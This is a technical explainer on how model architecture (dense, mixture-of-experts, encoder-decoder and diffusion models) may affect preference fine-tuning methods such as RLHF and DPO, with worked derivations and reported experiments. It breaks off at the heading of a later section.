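# How model architecture changes the behaviour of preference fine-tuning

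## What is preference fine-tuning, and how do the architectures differ?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, that uses *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, and human raters or another language model mark one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on many pairs shifts the model towards answers like the chosen ones. Developers often include refusals of dangerous requests among the chosen answers, so much of what is called safety training happens at this stage.

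Researchers developed most preference fine-tuning methods on dense decoder-only transformers, in which every parameter is used to process every token and each token draws only on the text before it. Many of the largest current models use a mixture-of-experts design instead. A smaller family, encoder-decoder models, uses one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. The loss functions apply unchanged to both of these designs, but few experiments have tested whether training behaves the same way when everything else is held equal.

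### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it puts a probability on every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The model is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, when it is viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In practice, people work with the logarithm of an answer's probability, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token.

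Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, code and books. It can then continue any text, but has no particular habit of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it that habit by training it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a small open model trained on 5.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, then about 608,000 SFT examples, then 60,800 preference pairs.

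Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons rather than more examples to imitate, partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Each pair also includes an answer for the model to move away from, which SFT data lacks.

### The reward model and the KL penalty

The older way to use preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a second network called the *reward model*. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Developers often make one by adding a linear layer on top of the SFT model, so that it outputs a score instead of a next token.

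Nobody has the true scores to train it on, only the pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, fills the gap by assuming that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad\text{with } r_1=r(x,y_1)\text{ and } r_2=r(x,y_2)$$

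Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, so with $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

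where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. Only differences count. Add ten points to every answer to some prompt and neither the predicted preferences nor the loss will change, a fact that turns out to be useful below.

With the reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy to write answers that score well. Left at that, the policy would drift towards whatever strange text happens to get a high score, since a reward model is only accurate on text resembling its training data. So the objective includes a charge for drifting:

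$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model and preserves some variety in its answers, whereas training on reward alone would tend to make the policy collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

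The policy has to learn by reinforcement learning because sampling discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives that ordinary training needs. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO also needs a critic, a model that estimates how much reward to expect. That makes four models in use at once. More recent algorithms such as GRPO don't use a critic.

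### From the optimum to DPO

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$ over the policy's own answers. Multiply the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, divide by whatever constant makes them sum to one again, and call the result $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

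The quantity to minimise then becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards answers with higher reward, and a smaller $\beta$ shifts them further. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives them equal probability, and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives the better answer a probability of 88%, which is $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ times that of the other. With $\beta=1$, the better answer's probability is only 55%.

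The formula is no recipe for training, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around that by reading it backwards. Solve for the reward and you get

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no reward model in it. Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, the logarithm of its probability under the policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the reference model:

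$$\rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w)-\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO), where $\theta$ denotes the parameters being trained. Each term $\beta\,\rho(y)$ acts as an *implicit reward*, and the difference between the two terms is the *margin*.

A single pair worked by hand shows what the loss responds to. Take $\beta=0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. Say that after some training the log-ratio to the reference is $+2$ for the chosen answer and $-3$ for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about a twentieth. The implicit rewards are $0.1\times 2=0.2$ and $0.1\times(-3)=-0.3$, so

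$$\text{margin}=0.2-(-0.3)=0.5,\qquad \sigma(0.5)\approx 0.622,\qquad \text{loss}=-\log 0.622\approx 0.474$$

At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Training has therefore lowered the loss on this pair, but it can still fall a good deal further. If $\beta$ were 0.5, as in the DPO paper's summarisation experiments, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, leaving little to learn from the pair. With a larger $\beta$, smaller movements away from the reference model are enough to make the loss small, which is how DPO keeps the policy close to the reference model without computing a KL penalty.

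For each pair, the DPO gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Pairs that the policy still puts in the wrong order have a negative margin, so they get larger updates. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is about 0.378 in the example, where the margin is 0.5, and would be about 0.622 for a margin of $-0.5$. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

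Log-ratios of $-1$ for the chosen answer and $-6$ for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, even though the chosen answer has become *less* likely than it was before training. The loss allows this outcome, which is called likelihood displacement.

DPO and RLHF have the same theoretical optimum but train on different data. In RLHF the policy generates new answers during training, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs that may well come from another model. The proof of the optimum also assumes a policy that can represent any distribution. A real network has a particular architecture and a limited number of training steps, so it only approximates the optimum. The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks.

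### What each token may attend to

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. An *attention* step mixes information between positions in the text. A *feed-forward network* then processes each position on its own. Decoder-only, encoder-decoder and encoder-only models differ in the attention step.

In attention, the new vector for position $i$ is a weighted average of the vectors $x_j$, $\sum_j w_{i,j}\,x_j$, and a mask determines which weights can be nonzero. A *causal* mask sets $w_{i,j}=0$ whenever $j>i$, so a position draws only on itself and earlier positions. A *fully visible* mask allows every weight to be nonzero. The clearest account of these masks is still in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), in which Raffel and colleagues introduced the encoder-decoder model T5.

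A *decoder-only* model treats the prompt and the answer as one sequence and applies the causal mask to all of it. Suppose the prompt is a contract followed by the request "List the termination clauses". Each token of the answer can attend to everything before it, including the contract and the request, but the request cannot affect the model's vectors for the contract, because it comes after the contract.

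An *encoder-decoder* model has two stacks of layers. The encoder reads the prompt with a fully visible mask, so every word of the contract and the request can attend to every other. The decoder writes the answer one token at a time under a causal mask, and each of its layers also uses cross-attention to read the encoder's whole output. The probability of an answer is still the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the DPO loss needs no change.

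An *encoder-only* model, the best known being BERT, keeps only the encoder, the half that reads the input. Every token attends to every other token. BERT has a special classification token, and the vector computed at that position is used to judge the whole text. An encoder-only model does not write answers token by token, so it cannot be the policy, but it can be a reward model, which only has to score finished answers.

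A hybrid, the *prefix language model*, has a single stack like a decoder-only model but a fully visible mask over the prompt. It is useful for separating the effects of two-way reading of the prompt from those of a second set of parameters, since encoder-decoder models introduce both together.

That second set of parameters makes it hard to compare the architectures fairly. As Raffel and colleagues explain, an encoder-decoder model with $L$ layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a decoder-only model with $2L$ layers, but uses about as much computation as one with $L$ layers, because each token passes through only one of the two stacks. A comparison can therefore match the models' parameters or their computation, but not both. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) turned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into an encoder-decoder model with 4 billion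 parameters that takes a similar amount of computation to run.

Zhang and colleagues call the decoder-only design the de facto standard for large language models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, describes the encoder-decoder design as still standard in machine translation, summarisation and speech recognition, but notes that decoder-only models have been taking over these tasks.

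### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

The mixture of experts (MoE) leaves attention alone and changes the feed-forward part. A *dense* model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token goes through it. An MoE layer has many smaller ones, the *experts*, and sends each token through only a few. For a token with vector $u$ arriving at a layer with $N$ experts, it works like this:

1. A small component called the *router* computes a score $s_i$ for every expert. Typically it takes the dot product of $u$ with a learned vector for each expert and passes the results through a softmax or a sigmoid function.
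2. The layer keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. This is *top-K routing*.
3. Each of the selected experts processes $u$.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's score, adds them up, and adds the sum to $u$.

As a formula:

$$h=u+\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{TopK}(s)} s_i\,E_i(u)$$

With four experts scoring 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, and $K=2$, the output is $u+0.45\,E_1(u)+0.30\,E_2(u)$. Experts 3 and 4 are not run for this token and receive no gradient from it. The next token, or the same token in the next layer, may go to entirely different experts.

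No one assigns subjects such as law or chemistry to the sub-networks called "experts". Any specialisation develops during training, and the combinations of experts matter more than the individual experts. In the model that Muennighoff and colleagues built, for example, each layer has 64 experts and uses 8 for any one token, which allows over four billion different combinations per layer. The model has 6.9 billion parameters in total and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token.

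Some designs add *shared experts*, which process every token regardless of the router. They are meant to learn what all text has in common, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. Researchers disagree on whether this works. In a controlled test with equal parameters and computation, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a shared expert performed slightly worse than none, and left it out. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer open model that sends each token to 6 of 64 routed experts plus 2 shared ones.

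### Keeping the experts busy

Routers tend to favour a few experts. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on learns faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it even more. In an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues without any countermeasure, the first MoE layer of a model sent every token to a single expert. It later began using a second, but nearly all the others stayed in memory unused. Uneven loads also waste hardware when the experts are on different chips, since all the chips wait for the busiest one. The remedies are called *load balancing*, and two are in common use.

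The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective. In the notation of Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, for a sequence of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{balance}}=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,\qquad f_i=\frac{N}{KT}\,\big(\text{number of tokens sent to expert } i\big),\qquad P_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_{i,t}$$

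where $s_{i,t}$ is the score of expert $i$ for token $t$. The scaling makes $f_i$ equal to 1 for an expert with exactly its even share of tokens. With softmax scores and a perfectly even load, the sum comes to 1. If all tokens go to one expert out of 64 with a score near 1, it comes to about 64. The counts $f_i$ have no useful gradient, so the pressure acts through the average scores $P_i$: training pushes down the scores of overloaded experts hardest.

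This pressure, however, is unrelated to predicting text well. Its gradient mixes with the gradient of the main loss and pulls the router, and the layers beneath it, in a different direction than the main loss alone would. Wang and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and found that a small $\alpha$ let the routing collapse, while a large one noticeably hurt the model.

Their alternative, bias adjustment, takes the balancing out of the loss. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$, starting at zero, and the router picks the top $K$ experts by $s_i+b_i$ instead of $s_i$. After each training batch, a rule that uses no gradient counts the tokens that went to each expert. It then raises the bias of experts with below-average load and lowers the bias of those with above-average load, by a small fixed step. The rule uses counts from past batches because using the current text would leak information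 about later tokens to earlier ones.

The bias affects which experts the layer selects, but not how much weight their outputs get. In the example of four experts above, if expert 2 is overloaded and expert 3 is underused, a step of 0.001 closes the gap of 0.10 between them by 0.002 per batch. After about 50 batches, expert 3 replaces expert 2 for this token, and its output enters the sum with its original score of 0.20 as the weight.

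Wang and colleagues compared the two methods by pretraining otherwise matching models. Bias adjustment balanced the load across experts much better than the auxiliary loss. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the busiest expert carried on average 72% more than its even share with the auxiliary loss and 4% more with bias adjustment. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 52% and 4%. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting unseen text, improved only slightly with bias adjustment, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

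Instella-MoE combines the two methods in pretraining, with bias adjustment as the main one and a very weak auxiliary loss in support. Its developers switched both off for DPO because they were concerned that balancing would change which experts a token goes to.

### Two separate choices

It is tempting to line up decoder-only, encoder-decoder and MoE as three rival architectures, but MoE answers a different question. The attention mask settles what a token can draw on. The choice between dense and MoE settles how many of the parameters process it. A designer can combine them freely:

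| | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Gemma 2 | OLMoE, Instella-MoE |
| Encoder-decoder | T5, Encoder-Decoder Gemma | Switch Transformers |

Most MoE language models are decoder-only. Google's Switch Transformers, an early and influential MoE family, is the standard exception. Comparing dense and MoE decoder-only models gives no information about encoders, and T5 results give none about routing.

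The strongest models with publicly downloadable weights are now in the MoE column. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues find the design across the leading open-weight systems of 2026, including Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. For each token, it uses about 16 of its 896 routed experts and about 104 billion parameters, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

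The matching problem also applies to model size, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters but only 104 billion active ones. OLMoE takes about as much compute to run as a dense model with 1 billion parameters but needs as much memory as one with 7 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues matched active parameters when they trained a dense model and an MoE model on the same data, and the MoE model reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens. The dense model would have been much stronger if they had matched total parameters. Anyone comparing how the two kinds of model respond to preference fine-tuning has to make the same choice, and also has to account for the models probably not being equally good before fine-tuning.

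## Why would architecture matter if the loss is the same?

There is a good argument that architecture wouldn't matter. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, depends only on the reward, the reference distribution and $\beta$, not on layers, experts or attention masks. If a dense model and an MoE model had the same output distribution for every prompt after SFT, and were trained with the same reward and $\beta$, they would have the same optimal policy.

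In practice, two models with different architectures never have exactly the same reference distribution, which may explain part of any difference between them after fine-tuning. Even if the reference distributions were identical, the fine-tuned models could still differ, because training only approximates the optimum, and a preference dataset contains only a couple of answers per prompt, so many policies fit it equally well.

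Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data contain one pair, in which A is preferred to B. A policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and one with 0.15, 0.05 and 0.8 both make A three times as likely as B. The DPO loss on this pair depends only on that ratio, so both policies have the same loss, although the second answers C most of the time. Which policy training ends up near depends on how the network changes the probability of C as gradient steps push A and B apart.

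### What a gradient step does to other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out the effect of a single step. The model trains on an example $u$, and the question is how its predictions on some other example $o$ change. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid o)\;\approx\;-\,\eta\;A(o)\;K(o,u)\;G(u)$$

The factor $G$ comes from the loss and gives the direction in which training pushes the outputs on $u$. The factor $A$ comes from the softmax and depends only on the current probabilities. The factor between them, $K$, is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, which multiplies the gradients of the network's outputs on $u$ and $o$. It is large when the weight changes that help with $u$ also alter the outputs on $o$. For example, training a small image classifier on a handwritten 4 also raised the probability of "4" for pictures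 of a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly.

Two models with identical output distributions and the same loss have the same $A$ and the same $G$. Any difference in how they respond to the step must come from $K$, which depends on the architecture. For DPO, the formula has two $K$ terms, one for the chosen answer and one, with the opposite sign, for the rejected answer. The analysis of longer training assumes that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable, which Ren and Sutherland checked on the image classifier and language models.

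An MoE model's kernel lacks some of the connections between tokens that a dense model's has. Experts learn only from the tokens they process, so two tokens with no expert in common in a layer cannot influence each other through that layer's expert weights. Within that layer, they can influence each other only through shared parts such as attention and the router. In OLMoE, where each token uses 8 of 64 experts, two tokens routed independently would share one expert per layer on average, whereas in a dense model they would share every feed-forward weight.

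In an MoE model, preference training on one answer might therefore affect other answers less. This inference could easily be wrong, because the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt often use similar words and probably go to many of the same experts.

*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where the output distribution and the loss are the same but the weight updates differ, which exposes the weak point in the argument that architecture doesn't matter. Two routes through an MoE layer differ in one expert, and the two experts happen to produce identical outputs for the current token. The token's probability is then the same on both routes, and so is any KL divergence computed from it. But the gradient goes to one expert on the first route and to the other on the second.

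Some of DPO's effects on other answers do not depend on a particular architecture. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and training pushes down the third with one step of size 1 directly on the logits (the raw scores before the softmax). The probabilities become about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The second token lost probability although training did not target it, and the most likely token gained from both of the others. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that it occurs in plain logistic regression, so any network with a softmax output should be prone to it.

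The effect is worst when the rejected answer was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same decomposition to models that process images and text. It attributes the effect to the gradient on these easy rejected answers, because DPO's weighting often doesn't reduce that gradient enough.

### Likelihood displacement and hidden states

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed theory of this effect so far, in terms of hidden states and output embeddings. The *hidden state* $h$ is the vector that the network's last layer produces from the text so far. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an *output embedding* $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$.

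Start with answers of a single token. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, the chosen embedding minus the rejected one, so the logit of every token $z$ changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$. The first theorem states that training pushes the chosen token's log-probability down harder, the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle\;+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\big\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

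The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The second is large when other probable tokens lie in the direction of the update.

A made-up example with one relevant dimension shows how this can go badly wrong. Suppose the embedding of "Yes" is $+1$, "No" is $-1$ and "Never" is $-2$. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the positive direction, because the difference between their embeddings is $-1-(-2)=+1$. Each unit of movement lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If "No" starts with a probability of 0.85, "Never" with 0.10 and "Yes" with 0.05, two units of movement leave "No" at 0.24 and "Yes" at 0.76. The loss has still improved, because "No" is now about 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times.

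With longer answers the hidden states matter too. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ for the same sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. In the theorem behind it, each inner product between two hidden states has its own coefficient between $-2$ and $2$. These coefficients turned out to be mostly positive in real models, and the score simply sets them all to 1.

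The theorems assume infinitely small training steps and, in their main versions, a single preference pair. They also treat every hidden state as a free parameter that training can move directly. This last assumption matters most here because it leaves everything below the output layer out of the analysis, including experts and encoders. Architecture can therefore enter the theory only through the values of the hidden states.

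In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt with single-token answers and recorded the largest drop in the chosen token's probability. They repeated this for ten prompts and averaged the results. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from ordinary preference datasets, grouped by CHES score. Chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores. The overlap in wording between the two answers did not predict this loss.

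The most important result for safety is that DPO training meant to make models refuse dangerous requests made them refuse less often. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models already refused most of the time before this training, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the preference pairs. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

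All of these were dense decoder-only models, so any conclusion about other architectures is inference. The score depends on hidden states, which an MoE or encoder-decoder model may well arrange differently. The same preference pair could then be harmless for one model and damaging for another. The theory gives no basis for predicting which architecture would be harmed more. Investigating this further would take little compute, since the scores require only a single forward pass over the dataset and no training.

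The single-prompt results also show how large a difference must be before it can be attributed to architecture. Training to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" by 0.22 in Gemma-2B, 0.69 in OLMo-1B and 0.96 in Llama-3-8B. These three models have the same type of architecture. A comparison of one dense model with one MoE model could therefore show a gap this large even if routing had no effect.

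### When a tiny update changes the route

The analysis of gradient steps assumes that small changes in the weights make small changes in the output. This can fail in an MoE model, because a small change in the weights can change which experts the router selects.

Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to the one with the higher score. For some token, expert 1 scores 0.501 and expert 2 scores 0.499. The model gives the next token of the chosen answer a probability of 0.7 if expert 1 processes the current token, and 0.2 if expert 2 does. A tiny update that swaps the two scores therefore lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.2. If the layer had averaged the two experts' predictions, weighted by score, the same update would have lowered the probability from 0.4505 to 0.4495.

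The token's log-probability drops by 1.25, which lowers the DPO margin by 0.125 at $\beta=0.1$. Backpropagation computes the gradient with expert 1 selected, so the gradient doesn't account for the effect of switching to another expert. Some reinforcement learning algorithms use an importance ratio, which is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Here that ratio would be 0.29, even though the update barely moved the weights.

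The example exaggerates the size of a typical jump. In a layer that uses 8 of 64 experts, a swap at the threshold replaces the expert with the smallest weight of the eight and leaves the other seven in place. But a large model has dozens of such layers, and a changed route in one layer changes the input to every router above it.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen et al., 2026) examines where these jumps lie. They occur wherever the last expert selected ties with the first one left out. Three or more experts can also tie at the threshold, but the space around such ties is vanishingly small compared with the space around two-way ties. If the router's input drifts at random, it eventually reaches a boundary with probability 1, and the first one it meets is a two-way tie. Once the typical size of the drift equals the distance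 to the nearest boundary, the chance of having crossed one is at least 32%.

Tran Huu and colleagues also tried smoothing the jumps by letting experts just below the threshold contribute a little. In a small language model with 16 experts, two per token, this lowered test perplexity from 35.52 to 34.35 but used an average of half an extra expert per token. When they phased the smoothing out during training and ran the finished model with ordinary routing, perplexity was still lower, at 34.62. So the jumps seem to harm training itself somewhat, at least in pretraining at this scale.

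Their theory is about changes in the router's input. Preference training changes weights, but an update to the lower layers also changes the input to every router above them. Two statistical papers, *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) and *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026), deal with the router's own weights. Both note that when experts' scores are nearly tied, a small change in those weights can activate different experts, so their error bounds have to count the possible routing patterns separately.

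Training updates are structured, though, and Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that structured changes may behave differently from random drift. Only measurements of routing drift can show how often preference training crosses a boundary.

### Diffusion language models

DPO's loss uses the log-probability of an answer, which encoder-decoder and MoE models can compute but diffusion language models generally can't. A *masked diffusion model* starts from an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over several passes, in no fixed order. It therefore has no left-to-right sequence of token log-probabilities to add up, and the exact likelihood is intractable.

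What such a model does have is a lower bound on the log-probability, the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO. To estimate it, one picks a random masking level $t$, blanks out that share of the answer to get $y_t$, and scores how well the model restores the missing tokens. The bound is the average over all levels and all masks:

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[\ell_\pi(y_t,t,y\mid x)\big]\;\le\;\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

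In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each log-probability in the DPO loss with this bound and trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 350,000 preference pairs. Each pair then needs four noisy estimates, because both answers are scored under both the policy and the reference model.

Noise in the margin makes training erratic and also shifts the average loss, because the loss is a curved function of the margin. If the true margin is 0, the loss should be 0.69. If the estimate is $+2$ half the time and $-2$ the other half, its average is still 0, but the average loss is 1.13.

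Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise in three ways. They draw eight samples per estimate instead of one. They spend those samples on eight different masking levels, with one mask each, rather than on several masks at the same level. And they use the same masks for the policy and the reference model, so that most of the noise cancels when the loss subtracts one estimate from the other. The sharing has by far the largest effect on the margin:

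| Samples per estimate | Same masks for both models | Variance of the margin | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K (school maths) | Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 8 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | no | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 15.6 |

In the last row, the variance of the margin is about a thousand times higher without shared masks, yet the maths score falls by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score goes up. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. A simpler reading is that the scores held up because the weights are updated by the gradient, and the gradient column shows that its variance was no higher than in the one-sample run.

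The finished model beat its SFT-only predecessor on all nine benchmarks, rising from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K. Using eight samples took about eight times the computation of ordinary DPO, but still less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. The experiment shows that DPO can work without exact likelihoods. It didn't include a left-to-right model trained on the same preference pairs, so we don't know whether DPO works as well without exact likelihoods as with them.

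Developers have since used the same substitution on larger models. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes diffusion models of up to 100 billion parameters trained with DPO on 1.5 million pairs, using one sample per estimate. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because the KL penalty also needs log-probabilities, and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also substitutes the ELBO for them. *DiRL* (2025) reports a partial solution for models that generate text block by block, because it can compute their token probabilities without bias.

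### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

To credit a difference after preference training to architecture, researchers have to rule out other differences between the models, starting with size. The result can depend on whether they match the models on computation or on parameters. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, trained dense and MoE versions of T5 on a small amount of text repeated many times. At similar computation per token, the MoE model had twice the parameters and overfitted much more. But when they roughly matched parameters, with 701 million in the MoE model and 784 million in the dense one, the two overfitted almost identically, although the MoE model used only 0.39 times the computation. Preference datasets are small, and developers sometimes train on them more than once, so the same problem may well exist in preference training.

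Differences in pretraining data and objective can also confound comparisons between architectures. T5 learned to fill in missing spans of text, while most decoder-only models learned to predict the next token, so comparing T5 with a typical decoder-only model varies both the objective and the architecture. Xue and colleagues trained three models on the same data with T5's objective. The encoder-decoder model clearly outperformed the decoder-only one, but an MoE decoder-only model with about as many parameters as the encoder-decoder performed almost as well.

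They conclude, following earlier work on a mixed training objective called UL2, that the objective explains more of the difference between the two families than the architecture does. Their three-way comparison supports the claim that parameter count accounts for most of the gap, but it can't by itself show that the objective matters more than the architecture, because all three models had the same objective. In a separate, more direct test of the objective, which kept T5's architecture fixed, switching to UL2 made the model overfit sooner on repeated text. Experimenters can partly avoid mixing the effects of architecture and pretraining by converting an existing model, as Zhang and colleagues did with Gemma 2, so that both versions share much of the same pretraining.

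Both models also need the same SFT data and a similar amount of SFT, because the argument from the shared optimum assumes identical reference distributions, and matching the SFT stage is the nearest practical approximation. The amount of SFT also affects DPO itself. Ren and Sutherland found that the longer a model had gone through SFT, the more its confidence in both the chosen and rejected answers decayed under DPO. A fixed preference dataset sampled from one of the two models would put the other at a disadvantage, because squeezing is strongest when the rejected answer is improbable under the model being trained.

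Each model needs its own search over the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of steps. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the learning rate and the kernel appear only as a product. If one architecture's kernel is twice as large as the other's, the same learning rate moves its predictions twice as far. That architecture would look more sensitive to preference training, but halving its learning rate would remove the difference.

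## Do encoder-decoder models respond differently from decoder-only models?

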